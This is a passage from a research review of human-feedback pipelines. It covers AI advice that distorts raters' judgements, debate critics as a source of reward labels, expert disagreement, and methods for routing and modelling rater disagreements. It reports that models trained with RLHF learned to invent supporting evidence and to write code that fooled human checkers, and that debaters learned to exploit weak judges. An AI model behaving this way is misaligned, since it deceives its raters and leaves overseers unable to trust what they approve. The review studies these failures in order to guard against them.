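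The single adviser's effect shows that AI help can distort comparisons between groups of raters. In 140 sessions, a participant started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. About half gave up the right answer. Mainstream participants did so 60% of the time and sceptics 39% of the time, perhaps because sceptics trusted the AI system less. The mainstream group started about four points ahead of the sceptics and finished eight points behind. Someone who saw only the final answers might have attributed this gap to knowledge or values, but much of it came from how readily each group believed the adviser.

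### An adviser who is usually right

An adviser who is wrong half the time is useful for experiments, but real AI systems are usually right much more often. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, the system answered 75% of questions correctly, and participants knew that its answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

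In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to the system, but they would have scored 75% by simply copying its answers. Some participants also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. They showed no statistically significant improvement over the others overall, but they were more accurate on the questions the system got wrong.

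In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They read the system's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to check, which the system had written. Those with the list averaged 73% and those without it 74%, about the same as the system's 75%.

After their research, participants were more confident in the system's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Recchia and colleagues offered the second wave of participants a bonus of $15 per correct answer, but this did not prevent the effect. They attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants may have checked a few true statements in the system's reasoning and concluded that the answer was true as well. Alternatively,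 the system may have failed on questions for which the available sources were also misleading, so that even an unbiased researcher would have gone wrong.

Ten more people did the same research without AI help. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 for the people who saw the system's answers and had no list. Two of the ten scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people who had help, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but we would expect this pattern if advice pulls everyone towards the adviser's level, including people who would have done better alone.

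A developer who uses agreement between raters to check whether AI help is working can be misled. If ten raters all copy an adviser that is right 75% of the time, they will always agree, but they will be wrong 25% of the time and will have learned nothing.

### When training raises approval but not correctness

The advisers in these experiments tried to persuade the judges but had not been trained on the judges' decisions. RLHF trains a model on people's decisions, so it can teach the model which mistakes people miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on questions about long texts and on programming problems. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct.

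After RLHF, people approved of the model's answers more often, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points on questions about texts and by 18 on programming problems. On the text questions, the model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. On the programming problems, it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

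This means the competence gap changes during training. If a developer measures before training how well raters spot errors, the figure may overstate their ability afterwards, because the remaining errors are the ones that raters don't notice.

Later experiments with AI judges have found similar behaviour. Carro and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) trained models to debate mathematical problems in front of a weaker judge, and that the models became more accurate but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues (2026), however, found that training with debate led to less of this exploitation than ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings.

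### Debate as a source of reward labels

Approving a wrong answer is particularly damaging in training because it teaches the model that the mistake is acceptable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested whether debate helps a judge reject wrong answers. The judges were AI models, so the study is only indirect evidence about human raters.

A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended it. Another copy of that model, the critic, decided whether to agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker judge then labelled the answer right or wrong. The comparison condition had no critic.

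Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 70% of answers are right, a judge who approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41%.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
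| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the three pairings that improved, judges approved wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

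Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings, and neither held in the other two. Five pairings are too few to tell which condition matters more, or whether both reflect the greater capability of the models in the successful pairings.

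The same two questions apply to human raters. In the medicine example, a critic might point out that the last sentence of response B is dangerous. That helps only if the critic knows more about the medicine than the rater does and the rater looks up the claim. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study had 20 minutes per question and were still often wrong when the system was wrong, so a rater with two minutes may believe whichever side sounds more certain. Before relying on a critic, a developer could test this by including some false objections among the reference items and counting how many the raters reject.

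### When the experts disagree too

All of these experiments need a reference answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) studies a task for which nobody has one, judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

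Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, preferences held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues built their test only from strongly confident preferences where the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels of the resulting 92 pairs 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% in the 50 pairs for which a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

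The 77% therefore comes from unusually clear cases. It also measures agreement with the preference of one confident colleague, which was used as the label, rather than with an established answer. On the unfiltered pairs, there is hardly any expert standard for a non-expert to reach.

The discussions provide some evidence about why the researchers disagreed. Baig and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, summarise 129 disagreements from the transcripts and assign each a main reason, so the share of disagreements attributed to each reason depends on how the model classified them.

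| Main reason | Share | Probable kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations of how a technique or a future AI system will behave | 23% | Beliefs about unsettled facts |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | Values, or beliefs about which research pays off |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Noise |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% | Competence gap |
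| Confusing text | 6% | Underspecification |
| Unclear how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it | 5% | Underspecification |
| Other reasons | 19% | Unknown |

AI help could plausibly correct the misreadings and fill the gaps in knowledge of earlier work, which together account for about a quarter of the disagreements. It would do less for disputes like the one between a researcher who favoured a proposal as a simple first step and a colleague who marked it down for lack of novelty. They understood each other after talking it over, but kept their rankings. This looks like a difference in values, though either might change their mind if they learned how often simple first steps lead to useful results.

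The AI models that Baig and colleagues tested would have given poor advice on these questions. The best, Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. Part of this gap seems to come from the models using a different criterion rather than from a lack of knowledge. The instructions asked judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models often did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals prompted by the same question, although there were only 18 such pairs. A non-expert who took such a model's advice would have learned the model's criterion and might have mistaken it for expertise.

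Researchers could settle some disputes about how techniques will behave by running the proposed experiments, each of which is meant to take one or two people about four months. People who had made opposite predictions could then compare them with the results and score a similar set of proposals. If they now made the same predictions but still preferred different proposals, their disagreement would more likely be about what research should aim for.

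## How can a pipeline send each disagreement to the right remedy?

A developer can route disagreements by asking raters more precise questions at the start and then working through the disputed comparisons in stages. Researchers have tested most of the stages separately, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on preference comparisons. The weakest stage is deciding whether a dispute is about facts or values, so it is safer to have a specialist check the facts in every dispute that remains after the earlier stages, not only in those that look factual.

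### A procedure in seven steps

| Step | What the developer does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the question | Ask for an overall choice, then ask separately what is true and what matters | Tested in parts, with mixed results |
| 2. Check the raters | Add reference items, and repeat some comparisons without telling the raters | Reference items are common, repeats are rare |
| 3. Collect reasons | Ask for a short reason and allow "cannot judge" | Tested on other labelling tasks |
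| 4. Clarify | Where raters read the task differently, rewrite it or add context, then ask again | Tested, with some failures |
| 5. Consult specialists | Send disputed facts to raters who did well on similar reference items | Common in medicine and law |
| 6. Ask again | Show the original raters what the specialists found, and let them answer in private | A proposal, though experiments on discussion are related |
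| 7. Keep the rest | Record the remaining split as a distribution or as separate groups | The models exist, but they can't tell a value from an error |

Chen and Zhang clarify ambiguous items before sending any to discussion, because earlier research found that discussion can fail when raters lack context. They allow exceptions, since people sometimes have to discuss a case to find out what context is missing.

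Risk and cost should also affect where each case goes. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026), a proposal for content moderation, sets a default action for each type of disagreement and lets other rules override it. A high-risk case goes to a person even when the judgements agree, while a low-risk dispute may not be worth the expense of human review. The high-risk rule matters for health answers because raters who agree may share a mistake.

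### Routing in practice

Chen and Zhang came closest to testing the idea. They used ratings they had already collected to simulate a system that added context to the most ambiguous tenth of items and new guidelines to the most disputed tenth. Average ambiguity and disagreement fell in both of their tasks, but the changes were not statistically significant, partly because at least 80% of items received no treatment. Their system also doesn't separate disputes about facts from disputes about values, since it sends both to discussion.

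Guidelines were expensive and didn't generalize well. The researchers paid 40 people $20 each for an hour of discussion and had 11 guidelines after removing duplicates, or about $73 per guideline. One was that comments about policies rather than people aren't toxic, which doesn't help with most comments. When Chen and Zhang applied the guidelines to every item, they found no significant benefit.

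Clarification doesn't always resolve disagreement. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), experts compared medical claims from Reddit with research abstracts. The researchers clarified the label definitions after the first round, but agreement on the next five claims remained low. They then in effect replaced the question, by removing claims that randomised trials couldn't settle and telling the experts which patients, treatment and outcome to consider.

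Two medical projects routed disagreements in simple ways. In one, *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), two clinicians scored passages for severity. The research team settled simple misunderstandings itself and sent questions of clinical judgement back to the clinicians, who agreed on most of them after discussion. Where they still differed, the team kept both scores but used the average as the final one, which might match neither clinician's view.

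The annotators in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) could decline to answer questions about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. If one declined, a senior haematologist checked the other's answer instead of accepting it by default. If both declined, the study dropped the question. Dropping questions is reasonable when testing an AI system, but a developer who drops every comparison that raters can't judge will have no training data on some of the hardest health questions. The haematologist also separated disagreements that would change a patient's treatment from those that wouldn't, which is a sensible way to decide which disagreements to spend money on.

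### An illustration with 1,000 health comparisons

All the rates in this example are invented. Three lay raters judge each of 1,000 comparisons of health answers. Each judgement takes two minutes and pays $0.50, or $15 an hour, which is close to what Chen and Zhang's raters earned. The raters agree on 600 comparisons and split on 400. Of the splits, 100 come from slips, 60 from unclear instructions, 140 from disputed facts and 100 from differing values.

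A specialist costs $10 per comparison (five minutes at $120 an hour) and is right about 90% of factual disputes. The lay majority is right about half of them. After the first round of ratings, which costs $1,500, the developer takes these steps:

- The same raters judge all 400 disputed comparisons again, for $600. This removes the slips.
- A staff member reads the raters' reasons for the other 300 and sorts them by cause, for $600.
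- The developer rewrites the instructions for the 60 unclear comparisons and collects new ratings, for $390. This settles them.
- A specialist judges the 140 factual disputes, for $1,400.
- Another 17 lay raters judge each of the 100 value disputes, for $850, so that each split rests on 20 votes.

Now suppose that the staff member sorts 20% of the factual disputes as value disputes, and 20% of the value disputes as factual.

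| | Majority of three | Specialist decides all 400 | Perfect sorting | 20% errors each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost after the first round | $0 | $4,000 | $3,840 | $3,828 |
| Factual disputes settled correctly (of 140) | 70 | 126 | 126 | 101 |
| Factual disputes recorded as values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Value disputes kept as splits (of 100) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Value disputes that a specialist decides | 0 | 100 | 0 | 20 |

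Even with perfect sorting, the pipeline costs almost as much as asking a specialist about everything. In return, the developer gets a record of how the public divides on 100 questions of value.

With sorting errors, 39 factual disputes end up with a wrong answer or an open split, compared with 14 under perfect sorting. The total cost hardly changes, so the developer couldn't detect the errors from the budget. Value disputes make up about 15% of the "factual" pile, while factual disputes make up 26% of the "values" pile. If there had been only 30 value disputes to begin with, more than half of the "values" pile would be factual disputes.

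Real sorting errors would probably cluster, which is worse than if they were scattered. A rater who writes "patients should be free to stop when they like" may be assuming that stopping is safe. If many raters write this about the same medicine, the staff member will misfile all of those comparisons, and the model will learn a consistent falsehood about it.

The developer can avoid guessing which disputes are about facts and which are about values by asking a specialist only the factual question in all 240. The lay raters then see the answer and choose again, and the developer keeps whatever split remains. This costs about $1,360 more than perfect sorting. If the raters accept the specialist's findings, this method settles 126 factual disputes correctly and leaves all 100 value disputes with the public.

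Neither version examines the 600 comparisons on which the raters agreed. If the raters all made the same mistake in 5% of those, 30 labels are wrong, which is more than the 25 that the sorting errors add. A specialist should therefore also check a sample of the unanimous comparisons, particularly those about dangerous treatments.

### Can raters answer the parts separately?

*Safe RLHF* (2023) provides evidence for having raters judge helpfulness and safety separately. Crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they judged responses on a single dimension. When they judged the two separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on separate judgements outperformed those trained on a single preference, although the training method also changed.

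Rating helpfulness and safety separately does not separate facts from values, though, because calling a response safe already involves a view of how much risk is acceptable. It also takes a value judgement away from the raters, since in Safe RLHF the developer decides during training how to weigh safety against helpfulness.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) give the main reason for caution in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They wrote simple rules about clothes, school meals, pet dogs and online comments, and collected judgements of 2,000 items for each. Some participants read the rule and decided whether an item broke it. Others never saw the rule and reported only whether each of three features was present, such as whether a dog was large. An item with any of the three features counted as a violation.

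The factual answers produced more violations than the direct judgements did, by an average of under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Reporting errors could explain some of the gap, because they add up across features. If people wrongly report each feature 5% of the time, 14% of innocent items will be reported as having at least one feature and count as violations. But such errors can't explain all of the gap, because people who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. Telling the other participants what the setting was didn't remove the gap.

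Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that people judge violations as a whole, and that developers can't rebuild these judgements from factual answers and a rule. However, many of the features in their study were matters of degree. Danger is also a matter of degree, so people may answer "Is this response dangerous?" more leniently once they know that a "yes" will block the response. The question "How many of every 100 patients who stop will go to hospital?" leaves less room for leniency, though the study didn't test questions of this kind.

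Another risk is that the parts leave out what makes a response good. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, told an AI model to do 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, then asked 51 lawyers to judge the results. Each lawyer chose the better of two documents for some tasks and, for others, scored documents against a rubric, a list of specific criteria that legal experts had written.

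| | Overall choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended ranking, after pooling the lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The difference in correlation looks large because pooling magnifies a modest advantage. There were about 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task. If each choice independently has a 66.9% chance of favouring the higher level, the majority of 17 will favour it 93% of the time. If the chance is 54.2%, the majority will favour it only 64% of the time.

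Length explains much of the lawyers' success. The better documents were usually longer, and after running 300 further comparisons in which they were shorter, Yang and colleagues estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Removing that share would lower the lawyers' accuracy from 66.9% to roughly 56%, close to the figure for rubrics. This adjustment may understate the lawyers' skill, since a thorough legal analysis often has to be long.

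The documents were also hard to tell apart with the rubrics, because the AI model's instructions varied qualities such as depth and nuance, while the criteria rewarded specific elements of each task. On about three quarters of criterion-by-criterion comparisons, documents of different levels scored the same. So the study is a good reason not to replace an overall choice with a checklist, but it doesn't show that raters can't answer a separate question about a disputed fact. A developer can ask for the overall choice first, as in step 1, and then ask about the fact.

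### When experts explain their own standards

Collecting reasons assumes that people can describe how they judge. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested this with nine experts who had scored business proposals on six dimensions. They tried to get a small language model (8 billion parameters) to reproduce each expert's scores. One method edited the model using a description of the expert's background. Adding the expert's stated criteria to that description made the predictions worse for seven experts and better for one.

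The experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising. A larger model might also make better use of the same descriptions. Still, the result supports asking raters for their reasons when they rate, and treating those reasons as clues.

The edited models matched experts' scores more often on some dimensions than on others: 36% of the time on technical validity, 33% on specificity, 10% on competitive advantage, 6% on need for the product and 4% on innovativeness. Lin and colleagues conclude that dimensions are harder to learn when they require outside knowledge or value judgements.

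That conclusion combines the two causes a developer most needs to separate. It also fits poorly with the result for market size, which requires outside knowledge but came second, at 34%. Random guesses on a ten-point scale would match 10% of the time, so match rates of 4% and 6% suggest that the models consistently used a different part of the scale from the experts. A consistent offset, such as always scoring two points too high, is a calibration problem whatever the subject.

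When experts rescored some proposals after about three months, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 25% fell by a point and 37.5% rose by a point. All three figures are exact eighths, so the sample may have been very small. But if experts' standards drift like this, a developer can't treat one round of expert scores as permanently correct on questions of value.

### Jury learning

Once the developer has dealt with slips, unclear tasks and disputed facts as far as possible, the remaining disagreement has to go into the training data in some form, along with any remaining errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models memorise wrong patterns, which reinforcement learning then amplifies.

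Jury learning keeps each rater's view and has the developer choose whose views count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used toxicity ratings from 17,280 people to train a model that predicts how each of them would score a new comment. The developer specifies a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit this description, averages the jurors' predicted scores within each jury, and takes the median of those averages.

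The predictions of individual scores were off by an average of 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a model that ignored who was rating. Content moderators designed juries more diverse than the original pool of raters, which changed 14% of the system's decisions.

If the disagreement came from rater error, the simulated jurors repeat the error. Taking the median protects against bad predictions about a few jurors, but not against a false belief that most of them hold. If most raters wrongly think a medicine is safe to stop, most juries drawn from them will too, and their agreement will make the answer look settled. The developer can correct this by seating pharmacists, but only if the data record which raters are pharmacists and the developer realises that the question is about pharmacology.

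### Distributions of scores

*Distributional Preference Learning* replaces each response's single score with a range. In one version, response A has an average score μ and a spread σ, and the model learns both from the formula

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose A has an average of 1 and a spread of 0.5, and B has an average of 1.5 and a spread of 1. Raters prefer B about 67% of the time. A cautious developer can instead rank responses by their scores at the bottom 1% of the range, which is μ − 2.33σ. That gives −0.16 for A and −0.83 for B, so A wins.

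The researchers tried this on Anthropic-HH, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model preferred the harmful response to 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. With cautious ranking, one distributional model preferred it for 13.4% of them, but its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

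Caution can help or hurt if the spread comes from error. In the medicine example, it would rightly penalise the response that some raters know to be dangerous. But if a minority wrongly believes that a safe vaccine is deadly, a response recommending the vaccine will also have a wide spread, and caution will penalise it too.

The method also doesn't keep track of who disagreed. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) argues that it can't represent how a rater's hidden context carries over from one comparison to the next. A developer therefore can't tell from the spreads whether the same people lose every time.

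Another option is to train an AI judge to predict what share of people would prefer each response, as in *Judging with Confidence* (2025). One training signal penalises the squared difference between the predicted share and each vote. If 60% prefer A, the average penalty is 0.24 for a prediction of 60% and 0.40 for a prediction of 100%, so predicting the true share minimises the average penalty. But the judge learns to predict opinion, even when that opinion is mistaken. If the other 40% prefer a false answer because they are misinformed, an accurate judge will still predict a 40% share for it.

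### Mixtures and personalised models

A mixture model learns several sets of preferences at once. *MiCRo* (2025) combines K Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores r_k, and gives them weights w_k that depend on the prompt x:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,A) - r_k(x,B)\big)$$

If a component with a weight of 0.6 prefers A 95% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.4 prefers B 95% of the time, A gets 59% of the votes. The components describe two groups with firm, opposing preferences, whereas a single score could look the same if every rater were nearly indifferent.

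*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses four components to learn from crowdworkers' comparisons of simulated robots. It weights the components based on the robot's movements, without using the rater's identity. It had the highest average result in each of three groups of tasks, though it wasn't the best on every task.

A shared misconception can easily become its own component in the model. Because the weights depend on the prompt, that component may then get the most weight on the prompts where the misconception does the most harm. For example, if misinformed raters disagree with the others mainly about one medicine, the model can learn to give their component extra weight on questions about that medicine.

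Personalised models fit each rater or user separately, which can matter even when the combined votes look alike. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes an experiment by Dumoulin and colleagues in which one rater liked both short and long texts but not medium ones. A model trained on that rater behaved very differently from one trained on two raters who each liked one extreme. Their solution was to train a separate model for every rater. This worked on artificial data, but they did not show that it worked at scale, and it included no way to handle new users.

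*PEBS* (2026) personalises much less. It estimates how each rater uses the scale and pulls uncertain estimates towards the group's average. This can correct for a rater who is harsh about everything, but not for one who is wrong about a single medicine.

A fully personalised model handles errors worst, because it repeats users' errors back to them. A user who wrongly believes that a medicine is safe to stop overnight will rate agreement highly, and the model will learn to agree. A developer could limit this by using one shared score for factual accuracy, based on the specialists' answers, and personalising only the score for how the response treats the user. Someone who values independence would then get a full explanation of the options, including the danger of stopping overnight.
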